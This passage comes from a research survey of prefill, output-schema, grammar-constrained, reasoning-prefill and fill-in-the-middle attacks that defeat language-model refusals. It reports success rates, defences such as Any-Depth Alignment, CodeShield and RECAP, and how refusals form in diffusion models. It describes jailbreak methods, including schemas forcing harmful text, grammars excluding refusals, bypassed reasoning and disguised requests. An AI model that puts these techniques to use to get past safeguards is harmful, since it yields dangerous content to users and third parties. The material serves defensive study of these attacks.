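Another experiment used attention, the mechanism through which each token takes in information from earlier ones. When Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no safety training:

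| Model | Harmful content, attention to prefill blocked | Harmful content, other attention blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 30% | 66% |

The base models depend on the prefill in the same way, and they have no refusal mechanism for a prefill to switch off. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through ordinary text continuation, which agrees with the earlier conditional-probability account. Safety training adds a smaller effect. When blocking attention made compliance less likely, the aligned model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. But the block restored refusals in only about a quarter of cases, so most of the prefill's effect must also travel by other routes. The results cover only 18 generated tokens, so they are weak evidence about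 what happens hundreds of tokens into an answer.

A defender's monitor can check the request before the answer begins, where no prefill can affect the result, as ordinary input filters already do. But Kwon's probe would make a poor general filter. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest, which use different wording. XSTest also contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The probe wrongly flagged 12% of these, and training it on more varied harmful requests raised that figure to 64%.

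*J-Anchor* (2026) bases a defence on the surviving signal. It measures harm and refusal in the hidden states before the prefill, then uses these measurements to adjust how the model processes the prefill and the rest of the answer. This requires no fine-tuning and no separately trained harm detector.

### Checking for harm during the answer

Zhang and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, which repeats the check as the answer grows. It relies on the header, a short series of tokens that marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the chat model's. In refusal training, the refusal comes straight after this header. The method inserts the header again in the middle of an answer, which puts the model back in the position where that training had its strongest effect.

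There are two variants. The "rethinking" variant works like this:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the answer so far.
2. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer and returns the refusal.
4. Otherwise it throws the copy away and continues the real answer.

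The other variant runs the inserted header through the network once, without generating extra text, and a linear probe classifies the hidden state at one of the header's tokens as harmful or harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 600,000 hidden states, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless answers. Its accuracy on validation data exceeded 99.5% in every model family they tried. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer were clearly less accurate, so the header seems to gather information that is otherwise spread across the text.

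These are the refusal rates of Gemma-2-9B after 500 fixed harmful tokens:

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate filter model | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% |

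The probe stayed close to 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. It also raised few false alarms, flagging 0.4% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 6.2% for rethinking, 8.6% for Granite Guardian and 20.6% for asking the model. Each check took about 25 milliseconds however long the answer was, while a separate filter took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer.

The near-perfect scores may somewhat overstate how well the probe detects harmful text, because it could have partly learned the style of one model. Its harmful training examples and the test prefills came from a jailbroken GPT model, while its harmless examples came from other collections. But the probe also worked when the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. Across four prompt-based attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, the share that passed every check was 2% for Gemma-2-9B, down from an average of 76.5% with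 no defence.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlap right after the prompt and separate as the answer gets longer. Kwon's probe was almost perfect at the end of the prompt, but Kwon compared openly harmful requests with everyday instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues drew on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests. If a request hides its purpose, a check during the answer can use more evidence than one at the end of the prompt.

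For Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, Zhang and colleagues could test only rethinking, because Anthropic's interface doesn't give access to hidden states. They approximated the header by adding another assistant message after the prefill. Without the defence, the model's refusal rate fell to between about 0% and 15% as the prefill grew. With it, the model refused at least 90% of the time at every prefill depth on all four benchmarks. Rethinking depends on how well the model already refuses, and it did worse on weakly aligned models such as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It also works only if whoever runs the model applies it, and a user with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

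### Prefill tests on current models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefills to date and covers 50 models with public weights. It used 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each, on the 179 requests of ClearHarm, a benchmark that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two judge models, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, rated the text the model generated but not the prefill. An attack counted as successful only if both judges found the answer harmful and GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored it at least 0.8 out of 1 for practical help.

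The most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. When attackers could use any of the 23 kinds, they succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model.

These figures are based on repeated attempts. A kind of prefill counts as successful if any of its five variants works, and the highest rates assume 115 tries per request. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests at least once, so weak refusals and repeated attempts explain much of its high rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently without a prefill, so attacks on them succeeded mostly because of the prefill.

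The attack's success rate depends heavily on the wording of the fixed opening. Across six recent models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, an opening that named the specific request on 47.1%, and the most effective kind on 73.7%. A test that uses only a general opening can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Within most model families, large and small versions were about equally vulnerable.

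Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer, resisted prefills better. The 23 kinds of prefill together succeeded on 75% of requests for the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, and on only 25% for gpt-oss-120b when the prefill was at the start of the reasoning. This resistance was easy to get around. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, success on gpt-oss-120b rose to at least 99%. A single prefill tailored to each model, which took little effort to make, succeeded on 92.2% of requests for gpt-oss-120b. On Qwen3-Next Thinking it succeeded on 54.8%, compared with about 32% for the best general kind.

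Several reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a successful attack, which is right for a user who runs the model locally and can read the reasoning. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show only the refusal.

Prefills can also make a model less capable. Prefills that bypassed gpt-oss-120b's reasoning lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The tailored prefill lowered it by 4.8 points. The ClearHarm results may not hold for harder technical tasks, because most of the requests need facts more than reasoning. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

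When a model's weights are public, users can also edit them to remove refusals. Edited versions of three of these models gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, roughly the same range as prefilling, which doesn't require changing the model.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports much lower rates. New safety training cut the success rate of prefill attacks on Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 6.74% to 1.86%, which the paper presents as evidence that the training affects more than the first refusal tokens. But the rate was already low before the new training, and the wording effects in ClearHarm suggest that stronger prefills could change the size of the reduction.

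Evidence on closed models is thinner, partly because some providers no longer accept prefills. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested hosted models and found that all those that accepted prefills were at least partly vulnerable. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 looks far more robust in this test than in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used long passages of detailed harmful text and looked only for refusal phrases, which probably explains part of the difference.

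Anthropic reports on prefills in the system cards it publishes with new models, and did so as early as May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have not become steadily more resistant. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though it resists misuse better overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 also continues more readily when the prefilled text shows it taking a harmful action that no user requested. The UK AI Security Institute saw this behaviour in its own tests, and Anthropic judged it neither fully new nor actively dangerous.

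## Fixing later tokens in left-to-right models

In a left-to-right model, fixed text later in an answer can't influence the words before it unless that text is also in the input. Users can fix later text through output formats and a reasoning model's intermediate steps. Many code models also have an infilling mode, which puts the fixed ending in the input.

### How an output format fixes text

Programs that read a model's answers need them in a predictable form. The user can supply a schema, which lists the fields of the answer and what each may contain, or a grammar, which is a more general set of rules for which strings are valid. While the model writes, a parser works out from the answer so far which tokens may come next, and the software removes all the others. When *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described this method, OpenAI's customers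 couldn't use it because they had no access to the model's probabilities. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered it as a feature, according to *ExtractBench* (2026).

For a request p and a grammar G, the model's probability for the next token becomes

$$P_G(y_t\mid p,y_{<t})=\frac{P(y_t\mid p,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v\in V_G}P(v\mid p,y_{<t})}\quad\text{if } y_t\in V_G,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

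where V_G is the set of tokens that still leave some way to finish a valid answer. If V_G contains only one token, that token gets probability 1, however unlikely it was before. A schema can therefore force a whole sentence at any point in the answer.

This differs from choosing among complete answers that contain the sentence. Take the model that refuses questions about bicycle repair, and suppose its answer has two sentences. The schema leaves the first one free and fixes the second as "Then pump up the tyre." Assume that only two first sentences are possible, with the same invented numbers as in the earlier prefill example:

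| First sentence | Its probability | Probability that the fixed sentence follows | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't help with bicycle repairs." | 0.999 | 0.0000001 | about 0.0000001 |
| "Patch the tube." | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

True conditioning compares the products and selects "Patch the tube" about 99% of the time. The software instead constrains one sentence at a time. Either first sentence can lead to a valid answer, so the software removes neither, and the model refuses with probability 0.999. The software then allows only the fixed sentence, so the usual result is "I can't help with bicycle repairs. Then pump up the tyre."

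*GrammarRL* (2026) explains that exact conditioning requires the total probability of all valid continuations at each step, which is generally impractical to compute. The distortion can be large even in tiny cases. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model produces all five-digit strings of zeros and ones with equal probability, and the grammar allows only zeros after an initial 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear 1 time in 17. With token removal it appears half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and only zeros can follow.

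A fixed ending is thus much weaker here than a prefill, but schemas can still defeat refusals in two ways. If a free field comes after the fixed sentence, the sentence acts as a prefill for that field. A grammar can also exclude the refusal itself. For example, if the first sentence had to begin with "Patch" or "Remove", the probability of "Patch the tube" would rise from 0.001 to 1.

### Literal text in a schema

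In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested schemas that fix harmful text. In their simplest attack, the user's prompt is harmless, but the schema forces the model to write the harmful request and a phrase of agreement, then leaves later fields free. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o. For the last column, the filter model Llama Guard 3 checked the schema first.

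| Model | Plain request | Fixed text in schema | Fixed text, schema checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% |

The attack moves the request out of the prompt as well as fixing the agreement, so the first two columns differ in both respects. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, an external filter replaced GPT-4o's own text with a short refusal for about 94% of the plain requests. Some of GPT-4o's rise to 100% may therefore come from avoiding this filter. On Llama-3.1-8B, a defence that examines only the prompt cut the success rate of one prompt-based attack from 65.9% to zero, but the same attack placed in a schema succeeded 74.1% of the time with or without the defence.

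A case study measured how likely Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model, was to refuse a harmful request. When asked directly, the model refused with a probability near 100%, and adding a phrase of agreement barely changed this. Requiring JSON output roughly halved the probability of a refusal. The schema with fixed harmful text eliminated direct refusals, though other safe continuations were still likely. Harmful tokens became the most likely ones only after a system prompt was added. The JSON format seems to weaken refusals, perhaps because refusal training rarely uses it, but the study covered only one model.

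Checking schemas for harmful text works less well when the attacker splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone. Averaged over five benchmarks, this split attack succeeded on 94.3% to 99.5% of requests to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-4o checked the prompt and schema together, the attack still succeeded on 75.8% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o. These rates are weaker evidence about the effect of fixing tokens, because much of the success comes from disguising the request.

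Changing the model also helps, but only partly. Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts a model's hidden states when they start to represent harmful content. On 50 AdvBench requests, it cut the success of the fixed-text schema on Llama-3-8B from 84% to 32%, and the share of valid outputs on harmless schemas fell by at most two percentage points. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues combined the schema with a prompt-based jailbreak, success was 78%, compared with 94% for the original model. A schema also limits what such a defence can do, because the model can't end its answer until the required fields are complete. The researchers propose that decoding software should always leave a refusal token available, whatever the grammar, but they didn't test the idea.

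They left out Anthropic's models, whose interface had no comparable schema feature when they ran their tests.

### Grammars that leave no room for a refusal

A grammar can affect refusal even if it contains no harmful text. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, sent requests for malicious programs to ten models and required the output to follow an ordinary Python grammar. "I cannot assist with that" isn't valid Python, so the software rules it out. The grammar fixes no particular tokens, but it limits what the model can put in the free positions.

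The requests came from two benchmarks, RMCBench and MalwareBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether each answer was harmful and, more strictly, whether the code did what the user had asked. In a sample of 100 answers, its judgements matched those of human raters 87% of the time on harmfulness and 85% on the stricter measure.

| Models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, Python grammar | Working as asked, no grammar | Working as asked, Python grammar |
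| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five through an API | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

Python still leaves a model some ways to decline, such as writing a comment or a program that does nothing. GPT-5 often produced an empty statement, and the attack success rate against it on RMCBench rose only from 32.1% to 55.5%. When Zhang, Lu and Li removed that statement from the grammar, the rate reached 70.3%.

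They then compared two kinds of preference training. One taught models to prefer a refusal in words to harmful code. The other, CodeShield, added a second preference, for harmless code unrelated to the request over harmful code. These are the average attack success rates under the Python grammar:

| Model | Original | Refusals in words only | CodeShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
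| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Training on refusals in words worked in the setting it covered, cutting Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate without the grammar from 28.4% to 5.4%, but very little of the effect carried over to code. More of it carried over in the other two models, which suggests that they learned something about the request as well as how to word a refusal.

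CodeShield also resisted most attacks when another model rewrote the grammar for up to ten rounds to exclude the harmless code. The highest attack success rate was 12.6%. The training examples covered many code structures, and it is hard to exclude them all without also excluding the malicious program. After training, Llama-3-8B's average score on two ordinary coding tests fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly. The output is safe, but the user gets irrelevant code with no explanation, which isn't a refusal in the usual sense.

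### Fixed text in a model's reasoning

Anyone who can edit a reasoning model's intermediate steps can put fixed text in front of the final answer without touching the answer itself.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning and made other models continue from them. Most of the models were versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from R1. The table shows the share of safe answers to 313 StrongREJECT requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

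| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the least safe model | Opening from the safest DeepSeek version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest of the DeepSeek versions when using its own reasoning, but with the unsafe opening it was less safe than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Qwen3-4B was safer than all the DeepSeek versions, but even the opening from the safest of them made it less safe.

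Reinforcement learning normally gives a model little practice with reasoning it wouldn't write itself, the exploration problem described earlier. Peng and colleagues supply that practice directly with a method called RECAP:

1. For half of the safety prompts, the software inserts flawed reasoning, 500 words long by default. Harmful requests get unsafe reasoning, and harmless ones get reasoning that leads to a refusal.
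2. The model continues the reasoning and writes an answer. It does this several times for each prompt.
3. Each answer i gets a reward R_i, which depends on the request and the final answer.
4. Training makes the model's own tokens more or less likely according to how the reward compares with the others in the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The inserted words provide context, but training doesn't make them more likely. The method discards a prompt if every answer gets zero reward, so the model must already recover from unsafe openings some of the time. The DeepSeek Llama model did, giving safe answers to 45.1% of the requests after an unsafe opening, but this requirement could be an obstacle for a model that almost never recovers.

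Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without inserted text. These are the shares of safe StrongREJECT answers:

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, no fixed text | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Llama 8B, unsafe opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Llama 8B, all reasoning replaced | not reported | 70.3% | 98.1% |
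| Qwen 14B, unsafe opening | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen 14B, all reasoning replaced | not reported | 73.5% | 96.5% |

When unsafe text replaces all the reasoning, the model cannot correct itself before the answer begins. The high scores in this setting therefore mean that it can also reject conclusions that appear to be its own. In another test, the attacker let the model finish, told it to start again and reinserted the flawed reasoning. After three rounds, the model trained with RECAP still gave safe answers 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the model with ordinary training.

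RECAP improved safety without making the model refuse more harmless questions. On XSTest's set of these, the Llama model's helpfulness score was 91.9% after RECAP, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training and 90.4% before either. The flawed reasoning inserted for harmless prompts probably helped, since it taught the model to abandon unjustified refusals. Scores on mathematics tests stayed about the same.

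The inserted reasoning has to be wrong for the training to help. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no inserted text, apparently because it could earn the reward simply by following that reasoning. Inserting text into every safety prompt made the model less safe than inserting it into half of them, because the model got too little practice at starting its own reasoning.

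All these tests used fairly small models. The fixed reasoning came from other models and was not tailored, though tailoring made prefills stronger in the tests by Struppek and colleagues. Peng and colleagues also used GCG to optimise the prompt so that the Llama model would start its reasoning with agreement. Under this attack, 88.1% of RECAP's answers were safe, well below its scores against reasoning taken from other models.

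### Fill-in-the-middle models

Fill-in-the-middle training lets a left-to-right model use text on both sides of a gap. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, showed that it takes only a change to the training data. The software cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle to the end. Take this short recipe:

| Original order | Order in training |
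| --- | --- |
| Knead the dough. | Knead the dough. |
| Let it rise for an hour. | Bake until brown. |
| Bake until brown. | Let it rise for an hour. |

Special marker tokens show the model where each part begins. It then learns to predict the rearranged text from left to right as usual. To fill a gap, the user supplies the text before it (the prefix, a) and the text after it (the suffix, b), and the model writes the middle, m:

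$$p(m\mid a,b)=\prod_i p_\theta(m^i\mid a,b,m^{<i})$$

Unlike a schema, this format puts the fixed ending in the input before the model writes its first free token. In the bicycle example, the model could use "Then pump up the tyre" to choose the first sentence. If its predictions were accurate, it would write "Patch the tube" about 99% of the time, as true conditioning requires. Whether a model with refusal training would do so needs to be tested, because that training normally uses chat transcripts, not the rearranged format.

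Bavarian and colleagues found that the method did not harm ordinary left-to-right writing, even when they rearranged a large fraction of the data, and they recommended it as a default. The *Stable Code* developers applied it at a rate of 50%, and in half of those cases put the suffix before the prefix (*Stable Code Technical Report*, 2024).

Infilling is mainly used for autocomplete in code editors. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports that commercial code assistants use small models of 3 to 7 billion parameters for this and larger ones for chat. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Completion to Editing* that infilling typically runs on base models without safety training. They add that the chat format conflicts with the infilling markers, so people usually ask chat models in words to fill a gap, which gives worse results.

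Their safety test is the closest there is to a direct comparison. It used harmful requests hidden in code, from a benchmark by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, who had scored answers with GPT-4. The attack success rates were:

| Model and format | Simpler attack | More complex attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder base, infilling | 100.0% | 97.5% |
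| Qwen2.5-Coder chat, search and replace | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, infilling | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 chat, search and replace | 5.5% | 7.1% |

In the search-and-replace format, the model first copies the code around the gap and then writes a new version of it, so it can also change some of the surrounding text. The chat models used this format and had safety training, and the table can't separate the effects of these differences. It does show that base models used for infilling almost never refuse, but those models had no refusal training, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed ending can cancel that training.

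Cheng and colleagues tested two commercial assistants in 2024 with 80 harmful requests. Their simpler attack put the request in a code file along with a neutral start to the answer. It succeeded 99.4% of the time on GitHub Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q. Without the neutral start, the rates fell to 7.5% and 5.0%. The neutral start's effect resembles that of a short prefill, but the low rates without it don't necessarily mean the assistants refused, because they mostly went back to completing code. The more complex attack succeeded 41.3% of the time on Copilot and 22.3% on Amazon Q.

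Zhang, Cui and colleagues instead list 98.8% and 99.4% for the two attacks on Copilot. Cheng and colleagues report the same figures for the simpler attack in Go and in Python, so the later table may have mislabelled them. These experiments tested code completion and didn't isolate the effect of a fixed ending.

No published work appears to test whether a chat-tuned left-to-right model still refuses in its native infilling mode. *From Output to Evaluation* (2025) studies instruction-tuned code models on infilling, but it measures code quality. A direct test would give one such model the same harmful requests in the same infilling format, with and without a fixed ending, and count the refusals. Chat-tuned diffusion models make this comparison easier because they can fill gaps without a special format.

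## How diffusion models refuse when no output tokens are fixed

If a diffusion model complies with most harmful requests anyway, a high attack success rate after a user fixes tokens is weak evidence that the fixed tokens made the model comply. A fair test therefore needs a baseline refusal rate, measured when the model fills in the whole answer itself.

### Answers to plain harmful requests

Four research groups have measured refusal without fixed tokens on the same open models. Wen and colleagues measured it as a baseline for their attacks, and *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did the same. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) studied how refusals form. The table shows the share of plain requests that produced a harmful answer.

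| Benchmark | Researchers | Judge | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 17.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| HarmBench | He and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama | 22% | 1% | – |
| HarmBench | Wang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 28.8% | 10.0% | – |
| JailbreakBench | Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| JailbreakBench | He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | – |
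| JailbreakBench | Wang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 1.0% | 2.0% | – |
| JailbreakBench | Shnaidman and colleagues | Llama Guard 2 | 1% | – | 50% |

Dream refuses nearly all harmful requests. Wen and colleagues scored models on StrongREJECT from 0 to 100, where lower means less harmful responses. Dream got 0.1, compared with 13.4 for LLaDA and 30.0 for MMaDA. But Dream also refuses many harmless requests. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an over-refusal rate of 33% for Dream on XSTest, the highest of the three models it compared.

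MMaDA has weak safety training and often fails to give a useful answer. On HarmBench, 87.3% of its answers contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier judged only 29.0% harmful. ReNeLLM, which hides the request in an invented scenario, lowered the harmful share to 2.5%, perhaps because the model lost track of the request. High attack success rates on MMaDA after a user fixes tokens are therefore poor evidence that those tokens prevented a refusal.

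LLaDA's results depend on the benchmark. HarmBench includes copyright requests and requests that need extra context, which ordinary refusal training may not cover well. Shnaidman and colleagues left out both types when they drew on HarmBench. The gap between 0.0% and 15% on JailbreakBench is harder to explain. The studies used different judges, but the keyword test, which uses no judge model, also gave different results, with 0% for Wen and colleagues and 29% for He and colleagues. Generation settings probably explain some of the difference. In an example from Wen and colleagues, LLaDA-1.5 refused a sensitive question when the answer was short and gave questionable content when it was long. A baseline is therefore most useful when it comes from the same experiment as the attack.

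Refusals in LLaDA and Dream come mostly from fine-tuning. On StrongREJECT, Wang and colleagues found that LLaDA gave harmful answers to 86.3% of requests before fine-tuning and 1.3% after, and Dream to 66.5% before and 1.9% after. The later preference training of LLaDA-1.5 seems to have added little. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it gave harmful answers to 16.7% of HarmBench requests, one percentage point below LLaDA's rate.

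### When a refusal forms

LLaDA's refusals are almost as uniform as those of Llama 2. In the StrongREJECT tests by Wang and colleagues, 97.4% of LLaDA's safe answers followed the same apologetic pattern. The researchers found that in both LLaDA and Dream, the words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Refusals usually start at the beginning of the answer, even though the decoding software could fill the end first.

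Jeung and colleagues' divergence measurements also showed that safety training had changed LLaDA's predictions most at the earliest steps, in all three decoding orders. The same was true of LLaDA-1.5, so preference training did not make the alignment noticeably deeper. The measurements follow a harmful answer written by the base model, one that the aligned model would rarely write itself, so safety training may still influence the later steps of an ordinary refusal.

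To test when refusal is determined, Shnaidman and colleagues found a refusal direction in LLaDA's hidden states and removed it during denoising. They adapted a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced for left-to-right models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). On JailbreakBench, refusals fell from 97% to 0%, and the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 99% to 16%. LLaDA generates its answer in blocks, and removing the direction only in the first few steps of each block had a much stronger effect than removing it only in the last few. Removing it in the first steps of just the first block worked about as well as doing so in every block. The early steps therefore largely determine whether LLaDA refuses, before most of the answer exists.

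Most of the effect came from changing the hidden states of the prompt, not those of the answer. A direction extracted from the formatting tokens before the user's request also worked about as well as one from the tokens after it. Those earlier tokens have no access to the request in a left-to-right model, but in LLaDA every token can take in information from every other. Fixed words in a diffusion model's answer can therefore affect the hidden states of the request, whereas a prefill can't change what a left-to-right model has already computed about it.

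### The argument that denoising corrects itself

He et al. argue that denoising makes diffusion models safer. They first tested GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. It succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work on Llama-3-8B. In the intermediate steps, the model sometimes produced agreeable words such as "Sure" and later replaced them with a refusal.

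To describe this mathematically, they number the steps from T, when the answer is all masks, down to 0, when it is finished. Let x_t be the distribution over texts at step t, and S the set of safe texts. The distance to safe text is the probability that the text is not in S:

$$D(x_t,S)=1-P[x_t\in S]$$

They then assume that each step shrinks this distance by a factor α_t, which is less than 1:

$$D(x_{t-1},S)\le \alpha_t\,D(x_t,S)$$

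Suppose an attack interferes at step t* and leaves the distance at no more than δ. Applying the inequality once for each remaining step gives their proposition:

$$D(x_0,S)\le \delta\prod_{t=1}^{t^*}\alpha_t$$

For example, say that an attack raises the chance of an unsafe answer to 80%. The bound on the final chance depends on how many steps remain and how much each one corrects:

| Steps left | Factor per step | Highest final chance of an unsafe answer |
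| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.9 | 3% |
| 32 | 0.99 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 52% |

The proof only multiplies the factors together, so the argument depends entirely on the assumption that each step shrinks the distance. He and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that denoising moves towards text that safety training has made probable. That is reasonable as long as a refusal is the most probable answer. But if a user has fixed "First take the wheel off the bicycle", the most probable completion is more repair instructions, and denoising would move towards those.

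In LLaDA, denoising can't change a token once the software has kept it. If a "Sure" later disappears, it must have been a tentative prediction that the software masked again. This kind of correction can't remove fixed tokens, because they are never tentative.

### How well the evidence supports self-correction

He and colleagues measured the 16% figure with LLaDA-1.5 forced to fill its answer strictly from left to right, to make the comparison with left-to-right models fair. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the model fills positions in its usual order. The model also gave harmful answers to 10% of plain requests in their tests, so GCG may have added only about six percentage points.

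GCG also did poorly when Shnaidman and colleagues tested it on LLaDA-1.5, lowering the model's refusal rate only from 98% to 97%. The cause could be the search method rather than self-correction, because GCG looks for a string that makes an agreeable opening more probable, and a diffusion model provides no exact probability for a whole opening.

To estimate the distance to safe text, He and colleagues sampled several answers at each denoising step and counted how many contained no phrase from a list of safety expressions. Under GCG, the average distance over 100 requests fell as denoising went on. The measure is crude, partly because the list includes "As an", so instructions for fixing a puncture would count as safe if they contained "As an alternative". Early samples may also be garbled, because the model predicts many tokens independently of one another, so a refusal that is already likely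 might not yet contain a recognisable phrase. Part of the measured fall could therefore come from refusals becoming readable rather than more probable.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by tracking refusal words in answers that turned out safe and those that turned out unsafe. They compiled a set of words that the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does on harmful requests. They recorded a refusal signal if one of these words was the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions at some point during denoising. They also measured persistence, the longest run of steps in which the total probability of these words stayed above a threshold.

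| Model and outcome | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal word kept | Average persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Tentative predictions can thus change toward refusal or away from it. He and colleagues observed that some refusals appear late, but nearly all the unsafe answers had shown a sign of refusal that disappeared as denoising continued. *GPO-V* (2026), a study of diffusion models that also process images, distinguishes immediate refusals from progressive ones, in which conflicting predictions appear while the model refines its answer.

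The 98% figure probably overstates how close the unsafe answers came to being refusals. Dream's word set includes "information" and "really", which can easily appear in a compliant answer. The researchers removed words that were common in answers to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming tasks, whose answers rarely contain such words. LLaDA gave very few unsafe answers to plain StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench requests, so many of the unsafe answers in the table probably came from attacks.

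### Requests inside a harmless document

He and colleagues found a way around the resistance they describe. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it in an invented scenario, worked much better on LLaDA than the other attacks they tried. Rewording alone succeeded on only 9% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 63% for the full attack, so the scenario evidently accounted for most of the attack's success.

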